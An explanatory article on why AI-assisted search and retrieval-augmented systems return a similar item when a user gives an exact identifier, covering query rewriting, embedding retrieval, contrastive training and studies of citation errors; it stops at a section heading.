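# When learned priors override exact identifiers in AI-assisted search and retrieval

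## Exact identifiers and the stages of AI search

In AI-assisted search, a language model may phrase the query, pick among the results, write the answer, or do all three. People use these systems to explore a topic and to find a particular item by its title or number. When they want a particular item, the system sometimes returns a similar one instead.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a case from medicine in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, returned the wrong paper. The model had web search available and was given the first author and title of a 2016 paper, "Impact of relapse site on oncological outcomes after radical nephroureterectomy" (the operation removes a kidney and its ureter). Asked for the reference, it returned a full one to "Clinical implications of intravesical recurrence after radical nephroureterectomy".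 Both are real 2016 papers on the same cancer, with Yamashita as first author. The requested paper is a one-page item in a supplement to the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, while the one returned is a seven-page article in the *International Journal of Urology*. An author who pasted in the result would, with nothing in the reference looking wrong, credit a claim about relapse site to a paper about recurrence in the bladder.

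In other fields a near miss can do more harm. A statute subsection may contain the exception to the rule in the subsection before it, in almost the same words. Two part numbers that differ by one character may belong to valves with different threads. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) documents the same problem with contracts. When a standard retrieval system was asked about Evelozcity's non-disclosure agreement, its top result was the heading of ROI Corporation's agreement. Such agreements are nearly identical apart from names and dates, so the wrong one may even contain a clause that answers the question correctly, but a lawyer still cannot use it because ROI Corporation's contract does not bind Evelozcity.

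### Identifiers and known-item search

An exact identifier is a string meant to pick out one item: a full title, a case citation, a statute section, a part number, a product code, or a DOI (digital object identifier, the registered code that most journal articles now carry). The international standard for DOIs, ISO's *Information and documentation* (2025), describes them as opaque strings, meaning that nobody should read a meaning into their characters. A full title differs because its words also describe the paper's subject, so a system that handles text by meaning can match some of them to other papers. For example, the two Yamashita titles end in the same three words.

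Known-item search, a term from library science, is a search for one particular item that the user already knows exists. Swanson's 1972 definition, given in *Searching Personal Collections* (2024), distinguishes it from subject search, which means finding everything on a topic, and reference search, which means finding the answer to a specific question. Lee, Renear and Smith (2006) noted with some surprise in *Known-Item Search* that this seemingly simple idea had received almost no analysis for decades. Hjørland's encyclopedia article *Known item search* reports their point that the item need not exist, since a reference can point to a document that nobody wrote. Librarians call such references bibliographical ghosts, and a search for one should return nothing. A famous example is a paper that many authors have cited but that its supposed author, the information scientist Gerald Salton, never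 wrote.

Searches for a known item are common. *SciToT* (Fris, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which they made up as much as 57% of queries for scientific literature. They are also relatively easy in library catalogs. Hjørland cites a study in which 88% of the people who ran one succeeded.

A topical search has many good answers, while a known-item search has only one. Someone who types "games similar to minecraft", an example from *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025), may be happy with the fourth-best game on the list. In a known-item search, partial answers normally don't help, as Kan and Poo (2005) wrote in *Known Item Queries*. They also complained that information retrieval research had concentrated on topical search and largely ignored known-item search. Their complaint is relevant to AI search because a system built and scored on topical relevance would get credit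 for returning the wrong Yamashita paper, which is highly relevant to the topic of the right one.

### Where the item can change

Most systems of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and a language model answers from them. Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many designs that followed. The item can change at any of the four stages between the user's request and the answer.

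The first stage is writing the query, where a model turns the user's message into one or more search strings. In query rewriting, the model may shorten the message, add terms, split it into several searches or replace the wording entirely. It may also skip the search and answer directly. Tang and colleagues explain that queries are rewritten because people's questions are short, often ambiguous, and seldom phrased like the text that answers them. That reason doesn't apply when the user has typed a title, which already matches the document word for word. In the same review, they note that a rewrite that strays too far still leads to an answer, but the answer is weaker and nothing shows where the loss occurred.

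The system next runs the search string against an index that the operator built in advance from the collection. The search returns a ranked list of candidates, often short passages rather than whole documents. Some indexes match on shared words, some on closeness of meaning, and many combine the two. A search by closeness of meaning can always return something, even if the collection doesn't contain the requested item, because some entry is always the nearest.

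The system then narrows the results to a shorter list or a single item, often using a slower model that reads the query and each candidate together. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, put the usual number of candidates at 50 to 1,000 and point out that reranking cannot recover a document that the first search missed. Reranking can also rank a similar item above the right one when both are on the list. Chat assistants that search the web have many sources to choose from. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources for each reference.

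In the last stage, a language model writes the answer from the request and the chosen passages. It generates the text a piece at a time, and nothing in an ordinary system forces it to copy an identifier from those passages. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a common pattern in which a model locates the right paper and then rebuilds the details from memory. They acknowledge in a footnote that the companies' interfaces do not show whether a given detail came from a retrieved page or from memory. The pattern is therefore a plausible inference from the kinds of mistakes the models made, but nobody has traced it directly.

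A simple system runs these stages once, in order. An agent, in which the model chooses its own next step, can repeat them, reading the results and then searching again with new words. Tang and colleagues observe that a single pass cannot recover from a bad first query. Repeating the search makes recovery possible, but the model can also take the words for its next query from a wrong result.

The Yamashita swap could have happened at any stage. GPT-5 might have searched with vague terms for the operation, or the index might have ranked the journal article above the supplement. The right entry might have been on the list but not been selected. Or GPT-5 might have found the right entry and written out a different one. All four errors would produce the same reference, so the finished answer alone is poor evidence of the cause.

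### Substitution and the errors next to it

Substitution is returning a real item other than the one the identifier names. Four other outcomes are easy to confuse with it.

Fabrication is returning an item or a detail that does not exist. ChatGPT-4o gave Hjørland a reference to an article by Kenneth Sayre, "Cybernetics and the Philosophy of Mind: The Neglected MacKay-McCulloch Exchange", in the journal *Kybernetes*. The journal is real, the volume, issue and year given are consistent, and Sayre wrote a book called *Cybernetics and the Philosophy of Mind*. But the article is not on the pages given, and a web search for the second half of its title found nothing. When Hjørland pointed out the error, ChatGPT-4o gave the same reference with a different issue number, which was also wrong.

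Omission means returning nothing or leaving out a detail. For 22 of the papers in Rao and Callison-Burch's test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash ran no search and gave no usable reference in its reply.

A system can also find the right item but get a detail wrong. When asked for a well-known 2012 paper by McAuley and Leskovec on social circles, Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct title, authors, year and venue, but listed the pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. The range it gave is the right length but starts nine pages too early.

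The result may also be a different but legitimate version of the same work. Hjørland gives the example of *Hamlet*. A request for it may mean the play, a Danish translation, one edition of that translation, or a particular copy on a shelf. For scientific papers, the versions are usually a preprint (posted before publication) and the journal article that follows it, each with its own DOI. The preprint is generally acceptable for a reader who wants the argument, but it may not be for an editor checking a page reference.

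These categories are hard to separate in practice, which affects the counts. Rao and Callison-Burch label each detail of a reference separately. In the Yamashita case, they count the title, journal and DOI as substituted but the volume, issue and pages as fabricated, even though they note that the latter fit the substituted journal. The labels therefore understate substitution in this case. They overstate it in others because a language model did part of the grading and tended to mark a preprint's DOI as belonging to a different paper. The human checker called these partial matches, and the disagreement covered 29 of the 76 DOIs that the checker reviewed.

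Substitution deserves its own category mainly because the obvious safeguard, checking that the paper exists, does not detect it. A fabricated DOI usually leads nowhere, but a substituted DOI leads to a real paper on the right subject, perhaps by the right author. To catch the error, someone has to compare the result with the original request.

### Learned priors and other causes

A learned prior is how likely a trained model rates different possibilities before it processes a particular request or document. A phone keyboard changes an unusual surname into a common word because of its learned prior. The prior usually helps, since people mostly type common words, but it does harm when the user needs the rare string. A prior overrides an identifier when the request contains enough to pick out one item but the output follows what is usual instead.

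In search, learned priors take two forms. One is the geometry of an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Training determines which differences between texts move their embeddings far apart and which have little effect. Shah and colleagues, reviewing other people's experiments, write that training tends to preserve broad meaning and blur serial numbers, rare names and technical terms. The system then finds an item of the right type but with the wrong identity.

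The other form is parametric memory, the facts a language model can produce from its trained weights without looking anything up. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 of the references and still got 85.1% of the details right. But 48 of those 49 papers were highly cited and had probably appeared many times in the training data. Rao and Callison-Burch interpret the nine-page error in the McAuley reference as typical of parametric memory, which kept the paper's length but lost its exact position.

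Learned priors don't cause every substitution. Sometimes the item is not in the index. Rao and Callison-Burch also ran lookups in bibliographic databases, and 11.1% of them found no record, most often for work on AI, where many workshop papers and preprints lack a registered identifier. When an item is missing, a library catalog usually returns an empty list, while a search by meaning returns a neighbouring item. The record may also contain an error, or the user may have copied the identifier wrongly.

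The system may instead have discarded the identifier when it built the index. This probably explains much of the Evelozcity failure. The retrieval system split each contract into 500-character passages, and the clause that answered the question did not contain the company's name, the one word that distinguished that contract from the others. When Reuter and colleagues attached a one-sentence summary of the contract to every passage, the same embedding model found the right clause.

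When a system returns a neighbour instead of the requested record, a simple test is to search the same index for the exact string. If the search finds the record, a missing record was not the cause.

### When a substitute is welcome

Some users want something other than what they typed. A person who misspells a title still wants the book. Users also misremember facts. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a user who half-remembers a film and thinks the actor was Tom Hanks, when it was Bill Paxton. A search that matches on Hanks will rank the right film lower. Large libraries once trained staff to handle mistaken requests. Hjørland describes how, when a request matched nothing in the catalog, staff could check it for errors, correct it, and obtain what the reader had meant instead of reporting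 that the library lacked the book.

A discontinued part is a slightly different case, because the user's number is correct but the item is no longer sold. The maker's replacement may be just what a mechanic needs, but the mechanic has to know that it is a replacement to check that it fits and to order the right number next time. Users also need to know about the corrected title and actor, because the system's guess about what they meant can be wrong. In all these cases the substitute may be the best available answer, and the remaining dispute is whether the system has to tell the user about the change.

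## How models rewrite a request before searching

Search engines corrected spelling and added synonyms long before language models existed, and misspelled queries are still a reason for rewriting. *DoTA-RAG* (2025), an entry in a competition for question-answering systems, at first left rewriting out because the methods tested had made answers less correct. On the day of the competition, questions such as "wut iz rajun cajun crawfsh festivl" returned few or irrelevant results, so *DoTA-RAG* added a rewriting step.

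Online shops rewrite queries for similar reasons. *PRECISE* (2026) describes a rewriting system for a shop whose customers mix Hindi and English. The model's first instructions were to translate the query and correct mistakes. A later version of the prompt added an instruction to leave words such as "kurti" (a kind of tunic) alone, because the catalog lists the garments under those names. The system rewrote only the more common queries, which made up 75% of search volume, because rewriting the millions of rare ones would have cost too much. An exact product code is probably a rare query, so it would have reached this shop's index unchanged for that reason alone.

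### OpenAI's CCR8 example

A chat assistant also rewrites requests because a message often makes sense only in context. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically turns a message into one or more targeted queries before it contacts a search provider. It may infer the user's city from their IP address and turn a request for restaurants "near me" into "top restaurants San Francisco". If the user once mentioned being vegan, the query can include that too.

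In the page's main example, a biotech researcher asks about the latest "development of drugs that target CCR8 for cancer". The first search might be for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". This rewrite keeps "drug", "development" and "CCR8", the name of a receptor on certain immune cells. It replaces "cancer" with "immunotherapy", one way of treating cancer, and "latest" with a year. Both changes are reasonable guesses about what the researcher wants, but a relevant paper from late 2024 would now match less well.

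After reading the first results, ChatGPT may send a narrower query such as "CHS-114 conference 2025", which replaces the user's code with the name of an experimental antibody against CCR8 that the user never typed. This is good research practice for a question about a whole class of drugs. If the user had asked for a particular document about CCR8, it could lead to a different one.

ChatGPT almost never searches for the user's exact words. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded ChatGPT's search queries between March and July 2026 for up to 80 questions from real users, each asked repeatedly. The question as typed was among the searches in 5.5% of runs with GPT-5.2 Instant and in none with the three later versions tested. These results are weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats identifiers, because a query counts as changed even if the model has only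 dropped "what is" from the front. Jiang and colleagues also excluded requests for a particular web destination, the kind closest to known-item search.

They also found that when the question was in Chinese, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in 67.0% and 69.6% of runs, respectively. This is more worrying for titles, because an English-only search could include a Chinese title only in translation or in Latin letters, and neither would match the characters on the document.

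### Forms of rewriting

When a model paraphrases a request, it replaces the user's wording with its own, so the identifier stays intact only if the model copies it exactly. A model is more likely to alter a title than a number, since a title reads like ordinary prose that could be improved. In a request for the Yamashita paper on "relapse site", a model might well change "relapse" to "recurrence", which means the same thing to a doctor but appears in the title of the wrong paper. *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) analyzes failed searches in which some rewrites left out keywords from the question and others introduced the wrong context.

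Rewording a question can change whether the model searches at all. In *How You Ask Matters!*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which the model decides when to retrieve documents. They had people reword questions without changing the meaning, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reversed its decision in up to 55% of cases. If the new wording leads the model to skip the search, it answers from what it learned in training.

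Expansion keeps the original query and adds words to it. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) compares several such methods. GenQR appends search terms supplied by a language model, and Query2Doc appends a whole passage that the model writes in the style of an answer. Expansion is safer than paraphrase because the identifier stays in the query. However, the identifier may now be one word among a hundred, and documents that match the other words can outrank the one that matches the identifier. Some systems repeat the original query several times to give it more weight.

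Splitting turns one message into several queries. If someone asks how subsection 4(2) of a statute differs from subsection 4(3), a good split produces a search for each, while a poor one leaves out the numbers and searches for the subject of the section. A common way to merge the results gives every query equal weight, so a query that has lost the identifier counts as much as one that kept it.

More queries can therefore make the results worse. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2026) tested GenQR on a standard set of web questions and measured what share of the relevant documents appeared in the top 100 results. The first few reformulations raised that share, but further ones brought in irrelevant documents and lowered it. The paper's system avoids this decline by scoring a limited number of candidates against the original query and using those scores to learn which reformulations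 to trust.

The most radical form of rewriting is HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model writes a made-up passage that would answer the question, and the system looks for real documents whose embeddings are close to the passage's. The idea is that an answer resembles other answers more closely than a question does. The passage need not be true, because it is used only to find similar documents, but V and colleagues warn that a false one can misdirect the search.

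HyDE looks like a poor choice for an exact identifier. If the model doesn't recognize a bare part number, it has to invent the part. Given the Yamashita title, it would probably write a plausible abstract about cancer returning after the operation that could match either paper equally well. *DoTA-RAG* tried and rejected HyDE, among other methods.

### When a rewrite helps and when it hurts

*Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (Kotte, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this question. Kotte, a researcher at Adobe, used three public test collections in which people had marked the relevant documents for each query. FiQA has 648 questions about finance and 57,000 documents, SciFact has 300 scientific claims and 5,000 documents, and TREC-COVID has 50 queries about the pandemic and 171,000 documents.

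Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, rewrote each query without seeing any documents. Kotte instructed it to improve retrieval by making the query clearer and "adding relevant context" while preserving the intent, a common instruction in commercial systems. Two dense retrievers, MPNet and BGE, then searched once with the original query and once with the rewrite. Kotte ran each retriever both in its standard form and after extra training on financial questions.

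The score was nDCG@10, or normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It gives credit for each relevant document, and less credit the further down the list it appears:

DCG@10 = sum over ranks i = 1 to 10 of (relevance of result i) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / (DCG@10 of the best possible ordering)

If a query has a single relevant document, the score is 1.0 when that document comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth, and 0 when it is not in the top ten.

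On FiQA, rewriting lowered the score in all four versions, by 9.0% on average. On SciFact it had no detectable effect. On TREC-COVID it raised the score by 5.1% on average, with gains in three of the four versions. The TREC-COVID result rests on only 50 queries and becomes marginal once Kotte corrects for running several tests, so the harm is better established than the benefit.

One rewrite replaced a general identifier with a more specific one. The FiQA query "Tax: 1099 paper form" became "Form 1099-NEC tax filing instructions". The 1099 is a family of US forms for reporting various kinds of income, and the 1099-NEC is the one for payments to freelancers. The relevant document was about printing 1099s in general, and the score fell from 0.63 to 0.

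On TREC-COVID, a model changed "2019-nCOV infection" to "COVID-19 infection" in a query about the severe course of the disease, and the score rose from 0.32 to 0.87. The older term was a provisional name from the first weeks of the pandemic, and most of the collection uses "COVID-19".

In both cases the model replaced the user's code with a related one. COVID-19 worked because, for this search, it was another name for the same thing, while the 1099-NEC is a different form from the other 1099s. A model that knew enough about tax forms and viruses could in principle make the good edit and avoid the bad one. But even a near-synonym can hurt the results if the collection doesn't use it. Kotte's rewriter changed "transfer stock into my Roth IRA" (a US retirement account) to "rollover stock". The relevant document used only "transfer", so the score fell from 1.0 to 0.

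### Two ratios for the direction of a change

Nearly all the rewrites replaced at least one word. On FiQA, about 95% did, whether the score rose, fell or stayed the same. Kotte concludes that the direction of the change matters, either toward the collection's vocabulary or away from it, and defines two ratios to measure this.

The vocabulary overlap ratio (VOR) is the share of the distinct words in a query that appear anywhere in its relevant documents:

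VOR = (query words found in the relevant documents) / (all query words)

The corpus term frequency ratio (CTF) compares a new word with the one it replaced:

CTF = (frequency of the new word in the collection) / (frequency of the old word)

A CTF above 1 means the model chose a more common word. Kotte takes the geometric mean when a query has several replacements. The table gives CTF separately for queries whose score got worse, got better or didn't change.

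| Collection | Mean change in nDCG@10 | VOR before → after | Median CTF, worse | Median CTF, better | Median CTF, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | −9.0% | 0.564 → 0.550 | 1.01 | 1.68 | 1.53 |
| SciFact | +0.3% | 0.521 → 0.535 | 0.74 | 1.45 | 1.11 |
| TREC-COVID | +5.1% | 0.978 → 0.975 | 1.99 | 2.54 | 2.81 |

The numbers only partly support Kotte's explanation. On FiQA, the overlap fell by a small but statistically significant amount. On TREC-COVID it hardly changed, so Kotte relies on CTF there, reporting a mean of 1,153 for the improved queries and 2.7 for the degraded ones. A few extreme replacements, such as "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19", account for most of that gap. The medians are much closer, and the highest is for the queries whose scores didn't change. Kotte acknowledges that both analyses are correlational.

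CTF would also be a bad guide for known-item search. An identifier is usually rare in a collection because it belongs to one item, so almost any replacement will be more common and push the ratio above 1. If a user searched for an obscure valve, a popular valve's part number would get a better CTF than the correct one.

### Cautious prompts and attempts to predict harm

Kotte also tried two other prompts on FiQA and measured the share of queries that scored worse after rewriting. This share was 35.3% with the standard prompt and 42.4% with an aggressive prompt that let the model add context and expand abbreviations. It fell to 23.6% with a minimal prompt, which included instructions to keep technical terms, names, numbers and acronyms unchanged.

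The careful instruction helped, but nearly a quarter of the queries still got worse. Kotte doesn't report whether this happened because the model disobeyed or because the ordinary words around the protected terms changed. Average VOR fell slightly more with the minimal prompt (by 0.025) than with the standard one (by 0.014), even though the minimal prompt did less harm, so the overlap figures don't show which explanation is right.

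A system that could predict which rewrites would harm retrieval could keep the original query in those cases. Kotte trained a simple classifier to do this, using the change in VOR, the share of new words and the change in length. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful rewrite above a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.593 on FiQA, 0.547 on SciFact and 0.612 on TREC-COVID. These results are weak, since chance would give 0.5, and a working system would probably do worse because computing VOR requires knowing the relevant documents before the search.

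When Kotte used the classifier to decide which queries to rewrite, the FiQA score was 0.499, compared with 0.500 for no rewriting. Even a perfect choice for every query would have reached only 0.530, so rewriting could add little for well-phrased questions in a field with stable terms.

The rewriter had only 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When Kotte repeated the FiQA test with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the score still fell by 7.7%. A large current model may be better at recognizing that 1099 and 1099-NEC are different, but Kotte didn't test one. OpenAI's CCR8 example is an illustration the company chose itself.

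No study from 2026 appears to have measured how often rewriting changes codes, numbers or titles. Kotte's queries are questions about a topic, and Kotte mentions changes to codes only as examples. A company that keeps both the user's message and the search string could measure this without much difficulty by extracting each identifier from the message and checking whether the same characters appear in the search string.

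### Search tools with fixed fields

Some searches don't use free text. To query a car marketplace or a company database, a model usually fills in the fields of an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this with live commercial services.

One of these services describes a field as "Vehicle condition: used or new." The field also accepts the code "cpo", for certified pre-owned, but the description omits it. When asked to find certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" in all 23 calls, and the service returned 21 plausible but wrong cars. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade, in which the model weakens the request to the nearest option in the documentation.

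The service reported no error because "used" is a valid value. It never received the words "certified pre-owned", so it had nothing to compare the value with. Even the automatic test that Li and colleagues had built to catch silent failures missed this one, because it checks whether a filter has any effect on the results, and the "used" filter did. Catching the mistake requires the user's original request.

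The field's description was partly responsible for the errors, because it reads like a complete list of accepted values. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with every accepted value written into the field's machine-readable definition. Across the two services tested this way, downgrades fell from 23 of 179 calls to 0 of 176. The models could tell certified pre-owned cars from other used cars, and they sent the exact code once the definition included it.

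A small change to a code can also make a search fail without an error. A people-search service returned 28,417 results for the seniority level "vp" and none for "vice_president". The same service expects a company size in the form "51,200". When Li and colleagues sent "51-200" instead, it ignored the field and returned 160,884 people, the same number as when they left the size out. Both responses reported success. A language model might easily tidy the comma into a hyphen, and a search for a part number could fail in the same way if a service ignores values it can't read.

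Gaps in documentation are common. Li and colleagues examined 2,501 public API descriptions with 721,320 fields and found that only 7.5% had a machine-readable list of accepted values. Many fields, such as a person's name, don't need one. The live tests covered a narrower group of cheap, read-only services, so they don't show how often downgrades happen in general. All four authors list an affiliation with Monid, the company whose gateway they used to reach the services.

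### Drift over several searches

An agent rewrites its query after each search, so small changes can add up to query drift, in which the query moves away from what the user asked for. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to a research search service in the second half of 2025. In a sample of sessions with two to ten queries, 37% of the steps moved to a different aspect of the topic, 32% nearly repeated the previous query, 22% narrowed it and 9% broadened it. After a move to a different aspect, the new results overlapped by about 7% with the old ones.

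In one session, an agent began with Napoleon's campaigns, narrowed the search to Italy in 1796, broadened it again and ended up at the Egyptian expedition. That path makes sense for an essay on Napoleon, but if the user had wanted a particular book on the Italian campaign, the last search would have been about the wrong campaign.

Ning and colleagues also found that, on average, 54% of the words an agent added to a query had already appeared in the text it had retrieved. For steps that narrowed the search, the figure was 78%. This fits the CCR8 example, where the drug code comes from the first page of results. An agent could pick up the title or number of a wrong first result in the same way. But the overlap doesn't prove that the agent took the words from the results. The logs also lack the users' original questions, so they show how far agents moved from their own first query, but not from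 the user's request.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when a question loses a specific name. The researchers replaced the technical terms in detailed research questions with generic ones and gave both versions to three research agents. One question was about how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches worms. When "a fungus" replaced the name, one agent wrote about a different genus of worm-trapping fungi and about structures in mushrooms. Its score against the original question fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

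Losing a name doesn't always make the answer worse. In another question, Wen and colleagues changed "sodium hydroxide" to "a base" and "zeolite" to "a mineral adsorbent". The agent discussed sodium hydroxide and zeolites anyway, and its score went up. Those are the usual materials for the job and more obvious guesses than *Duddingtonia flagrans*, so the model's learned prior led it to the right answer.

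When the questions were vaguer, fewer of the agents' search words came from the user. In most comparisons, more came from outside the question, earlier queries and retrieved text, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the models supplied these words from parametric memory. The cited sources supported the answers about as well as before, so checking the citations would not have revealed this change. The experiment probably overstates the risk from rewriting, though, because an agent that drops a name from its query can normally still see it in the user's message.

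Later searches can bring an exact string back. In the ChatGPT traces, GPT-5.4 Thinking put phrases in quotation marks, which usually limit a search to those exact words, in 1.0% of its first-round queries and 22.7% of later ones. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) reports that agents often return to an earlier query after a substantial rewrite. Doing so would restore any identifier the earlier query contained.

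Late recovery seems to be uncommon, however. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 830 difficult questions for which people had marked the documents containing the evidence. Most of the evidence the agents found came from their early searches. Runs that ended in a wrong answer went on much longer without finding the missing evidence. The most accurate agent made a median of 14 searches per question, compared with 33 for the least accurate.

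## Why embedding search returns near neighbours

An identifier that remains intact after rewriting must still affect the ranking. In a keyword index it does so almost automatically, because the index lists which documents contain each word. Dense retrieval has no such list. It ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's embedding, so a part number can affect the ranking only by changing some of the few hundred or few thousand numbers that represent the text.

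Dense retrieval became popular because it finds answers that use different words from the question. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage that answers it calls Sauron a "villain", so a keyword search for "bad guy" would have trouble finding it. The paper's retriever, DPR, has a simple design and became the standard model for later experiments.

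### From text to a nearest neighbour

DPR indexes English Wikipedia as 21 million passages of 100 words, each with the article's title in front. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. BERT, the language model inside DPR, receives the name of the singer Reba McEntire as "re", "ba", "mc", "ent" and "ire". A part number would similarly break into fragments that also occur in many other part numbers.

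Splitting words into fragments can make retrieval worse even before any embedding. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, tested BM25, the standard keyword method, on questions about particular people, places and works. BM25 found an answer for 71.4% of the questions when it matched whole words, but for only 66.2% when it matched BERT's fragments.

Next, an encoder (a neural network) reads the tokens and produces a single embedding, which in DPR has 768 numbers. DPR uses one BERT network for passages and another for questions, so the operator can encode all 21 million passages in advance and encode only the question at search time. The drawback is that the passage encoder must compress 100 words into 768 numbers with no information about which of those words somebody will search for.

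The system scores each passage by the dot product of the two embeddings. It multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

sim(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₇₆₈p₇₆₈

Many later systems first scale every embedding to length 1. The dot product then equals the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction.

Finally, a software library such as FAISS finds the passages with the highest scores, usually the top 20 to 100. DPR handled 995 questions per second this way on one server. None of these steps compares the characters in the query with the characters in a passage.

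### What contrastive training rewards

The encoders learn what to put into an embedding through contrastive training. Each training example has a question, a passage that answers it (the positive) and several passages that don't (the negatives). Training adjusts both networks to reduce this loss:

L = −log [ e^sim(q, positive) / ( e^sim(q, positive) + sum of e^sim(q, negative) over all negatives ) ]

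The loss is close to zero when the positive scores far above every negative. DPR trains on 128 questions at a time. To save computation, it uses the positives of the other 127 questions as each question's negatives.

Most of those negatives are easy. If the question is about a kidney operation, the other passages may be about volcanoes and film stars, so the topic alone distinguishes the right passage. Suppose the right passage scores 10 and the other 127 score 2 each. The loss is about 0.04, which leaves little to learn. If one more negative is a near-copy of the right passage with a different identifier, and it also scores 10, the loss rises to about 0.71. The networks can reduce it only by learning to separate the two passages. Shah and colleagues say in their review that a model learns only the distinctions that training forces it to make.

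DPR includes one harder negative for each question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer. In a test on real Google queries, adding these negatives raised the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages from 55.8% to 65.8%. But because these negatives share many words with the question, they mainly teach the networks that a passage can share words with a question without answering it. To learn identifiers, a model would need negatives with the same description but a different code, and a general question-and-answer collection is unlikely to have many of them.

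A rare string also has few chances to affect training. The word "valve" may help reduce the loss in hundreds of examples, while a particular part number probably appears in none.

### A worked example

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, each with a clear meaning. The first measures how much the text is about hydraulic valves, the second represents one particular part number, and the third covers everything else, such as fitting instructions. A user types a short description of the valve and its part number. The index contains the right page, which also has a long section on fitting, and a page about a similar valve that doesn't include the part number.

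| Text | Topic | Part number | Other content | Dot product with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0 | |
| Right page | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Similar valve | 0.98 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

The right page scores 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 ≈ 0.92, and the similar valve scores 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96. The wrong page ranks higher even though it doesn't contain the part number. The matching number adds only 0.04 to the right page's score. The fitting instructions lower it by about 0.08, because every embedding has length 1 and including the instructions shrinks the page's other components.

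The result depends on how much weight training gives the part number. If the part number's value were 0.50 in both the query and the right page, with the topic values reduced to keep each vector's length at 1, the query would be (0.87, 0.50, 0) and the right page (0.77, 0.50, 0.39). The right page would then score higher, 0.92 to 0.85.

Real embeddings have no value reserved for part numbers, and they spread information about any one string over many values. But their similarity scores can look much like those in the example. *SemanticALLI* (2026) describes a system that saves the answers to business questions and reuses them for similar questions. The paper gives two requests, "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel", whose embeddings from an OpenAI model have a cosine similarity of about 0.96. DDA and GA4 refer to incompatible ways of crediting revenue, so a system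 that relied on the embeddings alone would answer one request with the figures for the other. *LESER* (2025) describes a similar weakness in online shopping, where embeddings often work poorly for ISBNs, car part numbers and model codes such as "WD19TB", a Dell docking station.

### Rare names in EntityQuestions

The first large test of this weakness used people's names and other proper names. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) used 24 fixed patterns to turn facts from the database Wikidata into questions, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", and called the collection EntityQuestions. A retriever succeeds on a question if any of its top 20 passages contains the answer. The table compares BM25 with two versions of DPR, one trained on a single set of questions and the other on four. Natural Questions is the set of Google queries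 that both versions were trained on.

| Questions | DPR, one training set (%) | DPR, four training sets (%) | BM25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1 | 79.4 | 64.4 |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| "What is the capital of …?" | 77.3 | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| "Where was … born?" | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| "Who is …'s child?" | 19.2 | 33.8 | 85.0 |

DPR did well on names common in Wikipedia but quickly got worse as names became rarer. BM25 was less sensitive to how common a name was.

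Extra training on one question pattern nearly closed the gap for that pattern. Training DPR on birthplace questions raised its accuracy on them from 25.4% to 73.9%, even though the names in the training and test questions shared no tokens. So an encoder can learn to match a name it has never seen. However, this training lowered DPR's accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%, and its average accuracy across all of EntityQuestions reached only 56.2%.

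Most of the problem was in the passage encoder. When Sciavolino and colleagues trained only that encoder on birthplace questions, accuracy reached 72.8%, compared with 45.4% when they trained only the question encoder. In a plot of the embeddings, the passages that answered birthplace questions were close together before the training and more spread out afterwards. This suggests that DPR had encoded these passages as biographies, with too little detail to tell one person from another.

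A rare name works much like an identifier, and embedding search fails on it in the same way, by returning the right type of passage about the wrong person. But the questions in EntityQuestions ask for facts, and any passage that contains the answer counts as correct. If the question is where someone was born and the answer is Folkestone, a biography of someone else born there would count. The scores may therefore overstate how often either method found the right person.

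### SPAR and the limits of a single embedding

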